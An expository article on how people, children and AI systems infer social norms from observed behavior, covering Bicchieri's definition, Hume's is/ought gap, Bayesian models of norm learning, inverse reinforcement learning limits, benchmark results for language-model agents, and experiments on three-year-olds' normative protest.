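# How people and AI systems infer norms from observed behavior, and when they mistake what is common for what is required

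## What is the difference between a regularity, a norm and an obligation?

Norm inference means working out a group's rules by watching what its members do. People rely on it when they start at a new school, take a new job or move abroad, because most everyday rules are unwritten and unspoken. Developmental psychologists study it in children, and computer scientists have begun to study it in artificial agents and in language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is difficult in every case because a rule and a habit can produce the same behavior.

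A new employee notices on the first day that everyone in the office washes their coffee cup as soon as it is empty. The newcomer could explain this in at least six ways. The others may do it from a habit they formed at home. It may be convenient, since dried coffee is hard to scrub off. They may all like a tidy desk. It may be a convention that lets anybody find a clean cup when the office owns few. There may be a rule, with sour looks for anyone who leaves a cup in the sink. Or they may think it wrong, in this office or any other, to leave one's mess to the cleaner. The washing itself is a *regularity*, a pattern in what people do, whatever its cause. Seeing it does not show whether there is a norm behind it or whether the newcomer has any obligation to join in.

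### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" can mean what is normal or what is required. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people in a group do a *descriptive norm*, and what they approve or disapprove of an *injunctive norm*. Descriptive norms influence people by giving evidence of what is likely to work, and injunctive norms through the prospect of praise or blame. Since people mostly do what they approve of, the two are easy to confuse. In both cases, people act on their beliefs about the group, and those beliefs may be wrong.

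Littering made a good test because nearly everybody disapproves of it. The psychologists either cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage or strewed it with wrappers and cigarette butts, then watched 139 people return to their cars and find a handbill under the windshield wiper. On the littered floor, 41% of people dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. When an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain sight, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The drivers presumably disapproved of littering equally in all conditions, but they saw different evidence of what other people did there. The prediction that one piece of litter on clean ground reduces littering, by drawing attention to how clean the rest is, has not held up as well. According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Social Norms*, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues confirmed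 the effect of dirty surroundings but found that even a single piece can lead people to litter.

People can also hold the two kinds of belief at the same time. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of social reasoning, participants predicted that others would respond to a breach of a norm by gossiping, but said that others should not do so.

### When a regularity is a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given one of the most exact accounts of what must be true of a group for it to have a norm. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, takes a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

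1. Contingency: they know that R exists and applies in S.
2. Conditional preference: they prefer to follow R in S, provided that (a) they believe enough others follow it (*empirical expectations*), and (b) they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish or reward them (*normative expectations*).

The key word in the definition is "conditional". A behavior is conditional in this sense if people would stop doing it on learning that everyone else had stopped. People would still brush their teeth each morning and wear coats in a Pittsburgh winter, and Bicchieri therefore counts wearing winter coats as a collective habit. Fashion does depend on what others do, but nobody demands it, so it meets (a) but not (b). Under a convention such as driving on the right, each driver expects the others to conform and knows that they expect the same, but self-interest is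 enough to sustain it. Moral rules are, at least in principle, unconditional. Most people would refuse to kill even if killing had become common, though Bicchieri concedes that such commitments can break, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors.

The term "descriptive norm" causes confusion because researchers define it in two ways. By Cialdini and colleagues' definition, wearing a coat in Pittsburgh is a descriptive norm simply because most people there do it. Bicchieri reserves the term for things people do *because* others do them. Psychologists mostly use the wider sense.

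On this account, social norms apply to situations where each person gains by shirking, but everyone does better if nobody shirks. Suppose two colleagues share a sink. Let W mean washing one's cup and L mean leaving it, with one's own choice written first. A person who cares only about effort and a clean sink ranks the outcomes LW > WW > LL > WL. Leaving the cup is then better whatever the colleague does, so both end up with LL when they could have had WW, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A person who follows a norm of washing, and whose two expectations hold, ranks the outcomes WW > LL > LW > WL. Now washing is best if the colleague washes, and leaving is best if the colleague leaves. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, WW and LL, which is why a norm can collapse quickly once people see enough dirty cups.

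Behavior alone therefore does not identify a norm. "Dress-down Friday" in an office may be only a fashion, while a Los Angeles gang may punish members who break its dress code. A norm can even exist where hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favors explains why they worked at night, but a visitor would have seen few favors returned.

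Other theorists define norms by sanctions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a behavior as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Bicchieri disagrees. She holds that some people comply because they find others' expectations reasonable, and that a norm may go entirely unenforced. An office where everyone would mind a dirty cup but nobody would ever show it could have a norm against dirty cups under her definition, but not under the sanction-based one. The sanction-based definition is more practical for a learner, who can see a sour look but not an expectation, although people have few occasions for sour looks when everyone follows the norm.

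### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the new employee gets all of this right and the office does have a norm of washing cups, it does not follow that she ought to wash hers. David Hume, in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, and asked them to give a reason for the step. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, although Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that scholars dispute how to read the passage. The conclusion that she ought to wash her cup needs another premise, for instance that people ought not to make work for others, or that newcomers ought to respect harmless local customs.

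Injunctive norms are easy to mistake for obligations because they contain the word "should". *When Are Norms Prescriptive?* (Scharding and Warren, 2023) discusses an experiment on late taxpayers in Britain. Some read that nine out of ten people pay on time, and others read that nine out of ten agree everyone should. Both messages state facts about people, the first about their behavior and the second about their attitudes, and neither explains why paying on time is right. Scharding and Warren call a norm prescriptive only if it has a justification that doesn't depend on what people do or approve of.

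Some philosophers think the line between "is" and "ought" is less sharp than this, because words such as "cruel" describe an act and condemn it at the same time. "Sponging" might be the office equivalent. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the word already includes the missing premise that the act is wrong. A colleague who sees nothing wrong in leaving cups will accept every fact about the sink but refuse to call it "sponging".

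An "ought" can also give practical advice without stating an obligation. "You ought to wash it now, before the coffee dries" is advice on how to avoid scrubbing, so anyone who does not mind scrubbing can ignore it. Bicchieri calls this kind of "ought" prudential.

### Detecting a norm and endorsing it

*Norm detection* is concluding that a group has a rule, and *norm endorsement* is holding that people ought to follow it. Shapiro (2006) explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew much the same distinction. An atheist can report that Episcopalians require men to take off their hats in church, which Hart calls an external statement. "You ought to take off your hat" is an internal statement, which normally expresses acceptance of the rule. Acceptance in Hart's sense need not be moral approval, since a judge may apply the law only to earn a salary,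 and people may keep up a tradition they find objectionable.

Hart also names signs by which an observer can tell a social rule from a shared habit. Members criticize those who deviate, they regard the criticism as legitimate, and they treat the pattern as a standard for everyone. These are all facts about the group, so an observer can infer them from evidence, and can be wrong. Researchers often use simpler tests. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (2025) explicitly assumes that what walkers do most of the time, when they have an alternative and perhaps a more efficient one, is a social norm. The condition about alternatives helps to exclude behavior that is merely convenient, but a habit or a shared taste would still count as a norm. According to the survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), some programs that look for norms in groups of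 software agents count how often a behavior occurs, and others watch for sanctions. Even sincere approval can be hard to identify, since people may all privately dislike a norm and mistake each other's compliance for conviction, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Better evidence helps an observer detect a norm, but it doesn't strengthen the case for endorsing it. The newcomer may also be wrong that the office has a rule about washing cups but right that washing the cup is the decent thing to do.

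### Moral and conventional rules

People do not endorse all rules in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews research that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s. He asked children whether different kinds of misbehavior would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against them, and whether they would be wrong at a school in another country. Children typically answered yes to both questions about pushing a child off a swing, and no about offenses such as chewing gum in class. Turiel called the first kind of judgment moral and the second conventional, and most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday.

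The boundary between morality and convention is less certain. Turiel tied morality to harm, justice and rights. Richard Shweder's team found that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar judged it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel's side replied that these people believed the meal would deny the father's soul salvation, so their judgment was still about harm. Jonathan Haidt's team then asked about acts that were shocking but apparently harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog, and asked participants directly whether anyone was hurt. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral wrongs. Other researchers asked about whipping and slavery instead of schoolyard offenses, and the usual pattern of answers broke down, though critics contest their methods. Research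 has firmly established that children distinguish between kinds of rule, but not that these questions identify moral judgment in general.

### How language models meet norms

Children encounter such rules first-hand, but a language model learns mostly from text. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, engineers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable each time. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a scam email equally well. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers and behaves. Engineers train it on examples of good replies, and people, or other AI models working from written principles, judge its answers so that further adjustments favor the kind the judges prefer. In *Reading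 the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) object that such methods fit a model to individuals, or to an average of individuals, and not to the way a group enforces its rules. At both stages, the model encounters behavior mostly through someone's description of it, and people are more likely to write an angry note about a colleague who left a cup unwashed than to record that a colleague washed one.

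### Four errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) divides the learner's task into three parts: recognizing that a rule governs some behavior, inferring what the rule is, and working out whom it covers and when. A learner can make a mistake in any of these parts, and can also make one about endorsement.

A learner can see a norm where there is none. A visitor from a warm country who decided that Pittsburgh requires coats in winter would make this mistake. Young children also make it when they infer a rule from an action that gave no sign of one, a tendency known as promiscuous normativity.

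A learner can also be right that a norm exists but wrong about what it requires. Wynn and colleagues placed a language-model agent among others that answered it only if its messages obeyed a hidden rule. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol. The other agents also tended to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", but nobody enforced these habits. The newcomer's system learned a description in which all four were compulsory and invented a purpose for them, with triangles marking secondary points in lists.

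People can mistake the scope of a norm, meaning the people and situations it applies to. Someone who watches men take off their hats in an Episcopalian church may conclude that women must do so too, or that the rule also applies in libraries. Exceptions are even harder to learn from watching. Bicchieri notes that a norm of revenge usually applies only to members of a kin group, and doesn't apply if the death was an accident.

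Finally, a learner can endorse a norm because it exists. Scharding and Warren describe experiments in which Eriksson and colleagues told participants that "phooshing" or "quining" was common, or that people thought it desirable. Participants inferred that it was morally appropriate, even though the words don't refer to any behavior. Scharding and Warren treat this as simply an error, which is a little too harsh. In a group that mostly punishes wrongdoing, a common act is more likely to be harmless than a rare one, so the fact that an act is common is some evidence that it is acceptable. But someone who reasoned this way would also approve of bribery in an office where everyone takes bribes.

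## How can a learner infer a norm from behavior, and what can behavior not tell it?

A newcomer who sees her colleagues washing their cups has to weigh a norm against the other explanations. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in, gives the weight that each clean cup deserves. Write N for the hypothesis that the office has a norm of washing up, and D for what the newcomer sees. Then:

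P(N | D) = P(N) × P(D | N) / [P(N) × P(D | N) + P(not N) × P(D | not N)]

P(N) is the *prior*, the probability she gave to a norm before she looked. P(D | N) and P(D | not N) are the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of seeing that behavior if there is a norm and if there is none. The result is the *posterior*, the probability she should give to a norm afterwards.

### Five clean cups

Suppose the newcomer starts with a prior of 0.5 that there is a norm. She assumes that each colleague would wash their cup with probability 0.9 under a norm and 0.5 without one. She watches five colleagues, and all five wash their cups. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if there is a norm, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if there is none. Bayes' rule gives 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.03), so she should be about 95% sure that there is a norm.

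If four colleagues wash up and the fifth leaves a dirty cup, the likelihood is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, if there is a norm and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if there isn't, so the posterior is only about 0.68. One exception lowers it so much because each washer multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), while each person who leaves a cup divides them by five. It takes almost three washers to offset one dirty cup. A newcomer who thought such norms were rare and started with a prior of 0.05 would have reached only about 50% after five clean cups.

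The weakest assumption in this calculation is that only 50% of people would wash up at once without a norm. Dried coffee is hard to scrub off, so perhaps 90% would do it for that reason alone. Five clean cups would then be equally probable with and without a norm, and the newcomer's probability that a norm exists should stay at 0.5 however many colleagues she watches. Even if she only suspects this, the evidence is much weaker. If she thinks the rate without a norm is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, five clean cups raise her probability to about 0.66, and no number of clean cups can raise it above two thirds.

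The newcomer would learn more on a day when washing up is a nuisance. If the tap breaks and her colleagues carry their cups down two floors to rinse them, convenience no longer explains what they do. Reactions also help, as Tan and Ong (2019) found with 200 American adults in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. Participants read about a diner, Bailey, who left a tray on a restaurant table while another diner, Casey, looked on. They thought a norm of returning trays was less probable after Bailey left the tray, and more probable again if Casey then asked Bailey to return it. A story about littering gave the same pattern. A rebuke is strong evidence because people seldom rebuke each other over habits. If a sour look at the one dirty cup is ten times as probable with a norm as without, it raises the newcomer's probability that the norm exists from 0.68 back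 to about 0.95.

The calculation also assumes that the five colleagues act independently. If four of them were just copying the first, their clean cups would add little evidence.

### How people judge an unfamiliar group

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern when they know nothing about a group. They ran three experiments with 32 young adults each. In every trial, participants saw five identical cartoon characters, with a new design each time so that the group was unfamiliar. Four of the characters could travel toward a bottom corner of the screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. The fifth never showed either style, and the questions were about this character or its situation. Participants used a slider to rate how probable it was that a norm existed, both before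 and after the four moved.

In the first experiment, between one and four characters moved in a straight line and the rest stood still. Ratings began near 50%, rose above it with a single mover, and rose further with each additional one. In the second experiment, all four characters moved, either in a straight line or by jumping. Ratings fell below 50% when only one went straight, stayed near 50% when two did, and rose well above 50% when three or four did.

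The third experiment used the same four proportions and added a question about whether the fifth character *wanted* to move in a straight line. When 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the group went straight, the average ratings for a norm were 32, 57, 75 and 85%, and those for the desire were 55, 62, 68 and 74%. The group's behavior changed beliefs about a norm far more than beliefs about what one member wanted. This makes sense if people think of norms as shared and desires as personal, as Tan and Ong had proposed.

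Participants were also much more tolerant of exceptions than the newcomer in the worked example. When two of four characters went straight, participants were on average 57% sure of a norm, whereas the newcomer's likelihoods would have made her only about 11% sure. Participants' averages were close to the proportion of characters that went straight, so people may simply count instead of weighing likelihoods.

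Duan and colleagues compared two models in the first two experiments. One applied Bayes' rule to each participant's prior and estimates of how probable the behavior would be with and without a norm. The other, called frequency tracking, used only the count of what the characters did. Both models predicted the ratings, but frequency tracking no longer did so reliably in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between the experimental conditions. The Bayesian model did better, but not decisively. Its slopes were 0.49 and 0.31, with 95% intervals of −0.04 to 0.99 and −0.02 to 0.63, both of which include zero. The researchers still count this as a success because the estimated probability that each slope was above zero was about 97%.

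The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian model. A count gives much the same prediction for every trial in a condition, so it can explain little once the analysis accounts for differences between conditions. The Bayesian model used numbers that the participants had supplied, so its success may mean only that their answers were consistent with each other. The experiments give good evidence that people treat shared behavior as a matter of degree when asked about a norm, but weaker evidence that they do so by anything like Bayes' rule. A group that jumped would also have made a better test, because a straight line is the easiest way to a corner even without a norm.

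The third experiment also examined how people think norms and desires are related. Duan and colleagues compared three causal models. In the first, norms and desires influence action separately. In the second, norms also influence desires. In the third, norms influence action only by changing desires. The first model predicted the ratings best, though only slightly better than the second. Tan and Ong had found instead that participants expected a norm to change what people want as well as what they do. The difference may come from the examples, because most adults internalized the norm against littering long ago but have had no time to grow attached to a cartoon group's way of moving.

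However, learning about one cause of a behavior can change what a learner should infer about another, even when the causes are separate. If the newcomer learns that one colleague loves washing up, that colleague's clean cup becomes weaker evidence of a norm, as it would if washing up were convenient.

### Whom a rule covers

A learner who knows that a rule exists still has to work out whom it covers. Most rules cover only some people. For example, only cashiers may take money out of the till. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. People seldom spell out such limits, so a child who hears "don't do that" has to guess who else may not do it.

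Many psychologists think that learners fill this gap with a tribal bias, an automatic assumption that a group's ways bind only its own members. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues instead, notably in *Rational Rules* (2021), that people learn rules by sound statistical reasoning from the few examples they get. Nichols and colleagues had used this account to explain why people tend to learn rules against acts, such as dropping litter, instead of rules about outcomes, such as litter lying on the ground. If every scolding a child witnesses follows an act, a rule that covers only acts fits the examples more tightly.

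Under the *size principle*, when a narrow and a wide hypothesis both fit the examples, each further example that fits both makes the narrow one more probable relative to the wide one. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) used this principle to predict whom people would think a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each kind wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon wearers in turn and labeled each as breaking a rule. All four were of the same kind, which made up 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the island's inhabitants. Participants then decided whether a ribbon wearer of another kind was also breaking the rule.

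In one case, all four violators come from a group that makes up 20% of the island. If the rule covers only that group, the probability of this is 1, because only its members can violate the rule. If the rule covers everybody, a violator picked at random has a one in five chance of coming from that group, so the probability of four in a row is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 625 to 1. For a group that makes up 80% of the island, the ratio is 1 / 0.8⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. In general, n examples from a group that makes up a proportion β of the population favor the narrow rule by (1/β)ⁿ to 1. The formula assumes sampling with replacement, so the same violator could be picked twice.

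If a learner starts with no preference between the two rules, these ratios fix how often she should apply the rule to the other kind:

| Group's share of the island | Evidence for the narrow rule | Predicted inclusive answers | Adults' inclusive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% |

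Adults' answers moved in the right direction, but by much less than the evidence warranted. The evidence for the narrow rule is 256 times as strong in the 20% condition as in the 80% condition, yet the odds of a narrow answer rose only from about 1.1 to 2.6. In every condition, adults also applied the rule to outsiders more often than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues call this an inclusivity bias and suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. They point out that a learner who follows the size principle needs some such expectation, or she would never extend a rule beyond the group her examples came from.

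An inclusive prior explains only part of the gap. When the group made up the whole island, the examples favored neither rule and 70% of answers were inclusive, so 70% is a reasonable estimate of the prior. Bayes' rule then predicts 49% inclusive answers in the 80% condition, almost exactly what adults gave. But it predicts only 13% in the 50% condition and under 1% in the 20% condition, where adults gave 39% and 28%. The share of people who choose an answer is not the same as each person's confidence in it, but adults still seem to have given the four examples less weight than the size principle requires.

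The principle holds only if the examples are a random draw from all the people who break the rule. A newcomer who sits among the accountants will see only accountants rebuked for dirty cups, whether or not the rule also covers the sales team. Any participants who doubted that the video's four examples were a random draw had good reason to be cautious.

Partington and colleagues gave the same task to 120 children aged five to eight, with groups that made up 20% or 80% of the island. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like adults. They limited the rule to the group in the video in 33% of usable trials when that group was a small minority, and in 18% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds did so in only 8% and 15% of trials, and mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions. But when asked to put the rule into words, children gave narrow versions more often for the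 small group (45% of answers) than for the large one (31%), and the researchers saw this pattern even in the younger children. The younger children may therefore have noticed more than their yes-or-no judgments showed.

These results show that learners can infer narrow norms without a tribal bias, but not that people lack one. The kind of evidence probably matters a good deal. The children in Roberts and colleagues' studies of invented groups seemed more tribal, but they mostly heard what each group does, whereas participants here saw explicit violations.

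### What behavior cannot settle

All of these inferences assume that people mostly manage to do what they want, or what the norm requires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can establish this assumption. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their actions. A *reward function* R represents the goals by giving a value to each action in each situation. A *planner* p, which includes the person's good sense, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behavior. If π is what the person does in every situation, then p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

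For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behavior. One such planner produces the behavior no matter what the reward function is. So even an observer who could predict a person's every action could not rule out any reward function. For example, a colleague who washes her cup may value clean cups and act sensibly, hate clean cups and always do the opposite of what would please her, or care about nothing and wash up by rote.

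Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, as Occam's razor recommends, is not enough to identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and some of the shortest programs describe absurd explanations. One gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and has her pursue that reward perfectly. Another gives her no goals and a planner that produces her behavior regardless. Simplicity also cannot rule out an explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and acts against her own wishes, because reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation adds almost no code.

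A sensible explanation of people's behavior is probably longer than the shortest silly ones, because it has to record where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to treat this effect as a mistake and include its size, which differed between chocolate and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove this part of their case.

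They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that the learner cannot get these from behavior alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others have slipped up. The paper presents its result as an instance of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought", but the parallel is only partial. What a colleague wants is a fact, so the theorem is about inferring one fact, what she wants, from another, how she behaves. Getting from what she wants to what anyone is obliged to do would be a further step.

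The same ambiguity affects norms. If everyone in an office washes up, they may be obeying a norm of washing up or breaking a norm against it. A visitor who inferred the speed limit from a road where nearly everyone speeds would mistake a violation for the norm. In practice, it matters how wrong a learner's assumptions can be before they lead her to false conclusions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers this mathematically for the field's most common models of behavior. It gives exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each model before the model produces false conclusions about that person's goals.

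### An algorithm that learns rules by watching

A program that infers norms has to have its assumptions written into it, which makes them easy to inspect. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built one for a simulated world in which agents gather apples. The apples grow back more slowly when agents strip an orchard or let the nearby river get dirty. Some of the land belongs to particular agents, and each agent looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". The program assumes that everyone follows the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It works as follows:

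1. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a prior of 0.05. The list includes sensible rules, such as not taking apples from other agents' land, and pointless ones, such as not moving while facing north.
2. For each norm, it works out how good every available action would be for the other agents if that norm alone were in force. An apple is worth 1 point, an action costs 0.01 and breaking a prohibition costs 1.
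3. It turns these values into likelihoods. The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value, so agents usually choose well but sometimes choose badly.
4. It watches what the agents do and updates the probability of each norm separately by Bayes' rule.
5. Once a norm reaches 0.95, it obeys that norm.

The second step accounts for the possibility that an agent did something only because it was convenient. Behavior that the agent would have chosen without a norm provides little evidence that one exists. But an agent that walks past ripe apples on a neighbor's land has given up points, and a prohibition would explain why.

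In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. Within 300 time steps it had accepted, on average, 83% of the real norms, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly nine false norms alongside four real ones. This share fell as the learner watched longer. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it had accepted were real.

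Many of the false rules came from regularities with other causes. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river so regularly that it hardly ever got that dirty, which gave the learner no chance to observe anyone moving in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Other errors were less serious. The learner inferred that cleaners must clean the river once it is 40% dirty, which was true but redundant, because they already had to clean it at 30%. This happened because the program updated each norm separately, without checking whether one rule already accounted for the evidence for the other.

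The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers were required to pay cleaners in apples, but they often had to chase a cleaner across the map to do so and frequently failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 0.4. It took the missed payments as evidence that there was no duty to pay, because its model of the agents made too little allowance for farmers who tried to pay and failed.

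Prohibitions were generally easier to pass on than obligations. When agents had limited lifespans and novices replaced the dead, a prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, while obligations died out even when they lived 600. Every agent shows at every step whether it is respecting a prohibition, but a novice can learn a cleaner's duties only by watching a cleaner, and only when the river is dirty.

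The program had considerable advantages over a newcomer in an office. It saw every action, had a reasonably accurate model of how the world worked, and began with a list of possible norms that included the right ones. It also assumed that everyone else already knew the norms for certain. When the researchers put three learners together with no norms to begin with, that assumption was false. But each learner tried out possible rules, the others took its behavior as evidence of a norm, and in time all three agreed on a set of rules. The group then had real norms, though many were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

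Agents built on language models do not need a list of possible norms written out for them, but they often fail to infer the norm from what they see. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed such agents in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. Any agent that broke the rule got a red X that everyone could see. A newcomer agent watched and acted for 200 steps, then had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working the rule out.

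The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they had seen others break it, and hardly at all after they had seen others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move close to members of another group. It then watched other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but gave up the belief only after it received a penalty that did not fit the belief. Since every violation in this world received a red X, the first unpenalized move was enough to disprove the belief.

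The same model was better at ignoring habits. Li and colleagues took eight rules it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, unlike the system in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, which had made the group's habits compulsory. With two of the eight rules, however, the habit distracted the model enough that it no longer performed perfectly.

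## Do young children see a rule in a single action?

Three-year-olds seem to need much less evidence to infer a rule than the language-model agents in *NormGym* did. In several experiments, children of this age watched an adult do something odd with an unfamiliar object and then objected when a puppet did it differently.

Psychologists study young children's objections because other behavior is harder to interpret. Interviews about right and wrong work poorly with very young children, and a child who copies an adult may simply like the action or fear a scolding. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2018), in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, therefore prefer to see whether a child steps in when someone else breaks a rule in a way that doesn't harm the child.

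In the standard procedure, an adult does something with a set of objects, the child gets a turn, and then a hand puppet does something different. Coders record from video whether the child objects, corrects the puppet or tells on it. Researchers call such a reaction *normative protest* and treat it as a sign that the child sees a rule. The coders also record the child's wording. "It doesn't go like that" appeals to a standard, whereas "Don't put it there!" may express only what the child wants. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes*, takes impersonal wording as clear evidence that children are expressing more than a personal preference.

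Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello ran the first such experiment in 2008, with invented games. An adult showed two- and three-year-olds how to play "daxing" and pointed out an action that was wrong. A puppet then said she would play daxing too, and did the wrong action. Three-year-olds objected, often by telling her how one must do it. They objected less when she did the same thing after saying only that she would show them something. Two-year-olds followed the same pattern but used less normative language. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) found in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* that even 18-month-olds will correct someone who departs from a simple game. But the adult in the daxing experiment had told the children what was right and wrong, so they did not have to infer a rule.

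### An adult who seems to know

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed the instruction. They tested 64 German-speaking three-year-olds on four tasks each. In one task, a man put a small block on a Styrofoam board and pushed it into a gutter with a suction cup while a puppet, Max, "slept". After the child's turn, Max put the block on the board and tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter.

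The man never named the game or said that anything was right or wrong. With half the children, he used the child's name and made eye contact, as a teacher would. With the other half, he was a stranger working at a separate table who never looked at them. In each group, he handled the objects as if he knew them well for some children, while for others he came across them by chance, looked puzzled and shrugged as he went along. Each combination had 16 children, and the table gives the number who protested in at least one task.

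| | Man addressed the child | Man ignored the child |
|---|---|---|
| Acted as if the objects were familiar | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Seemed to make the action up | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Overall, children protested in 62% of tasks when the man seemed to know the objects and in 28% when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he addressed them made no difference. This doesn't fit well with the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that eye contact and the use of a child's name prompt the child to treat what they are then shown as general knowledge. Teaching may still matter in other ways. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, a 2015 experiment by Butler and colleagues found that children held on to a norm more firmly despite contrary evidence if an adult had taught it to them.

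Children also copied the man more often when he seemed to know what he was doing, so they might have protested only because Max did something different from what they had just done. The researchers therefore looked separately at the tasks in which a child had copied the man fully. Children protested in 70% of these tasks when he had seemed familiar with the objects and in 42% when he had not, so his manner mattered even among children who had done the same thing. Copying mattered too, since children who had not copied him at all hardly ever protested.

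It is less clear which part of the man's manner mattered. In the confident version, he also raised his index finger three times and hummed with a rising tone. The researchers intended these as signs of familiarity, but a raised finger can also mean "watch carefully". The scores also combined both kinds of wording, so a child who only said "Take the thing!" counted as protesting.

### Junk from a trash bag

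About half the children protested even when the man had seemed to be making the action up. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that three-year-olds may assume by default that what adults do follows rules, and called them "promiscuous normativists". They also acknowledged a simpler explanation, that what happened before the main tasks may have taught the children that correcting Max was part of the session. The children had watched Max try to push a ball through a hole with his nose and draw with the wrong end of a pencil. If they didn't step in, Max asked how it worked, and if that failed, the experimenter asked them to help him.

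*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) therefore examined a case with no sign of a rule. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it, three-year-olds happened to see an unknown adult take some junk out of a trash bag and do something brief and pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. In another condition, the adult first said "Look!" A puppet then used the junk to reach a similar result in a slightly different way. Children protested in both conditions, but they did not treat the action as a rule when the adult seemed to have done it unintentionally.

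The accident condition helps answer the worry about Max, because a child who had merely learned to correct puppets would have corrected them after an accident too. The result also suggests that children need to see only that someone acted on purpose.

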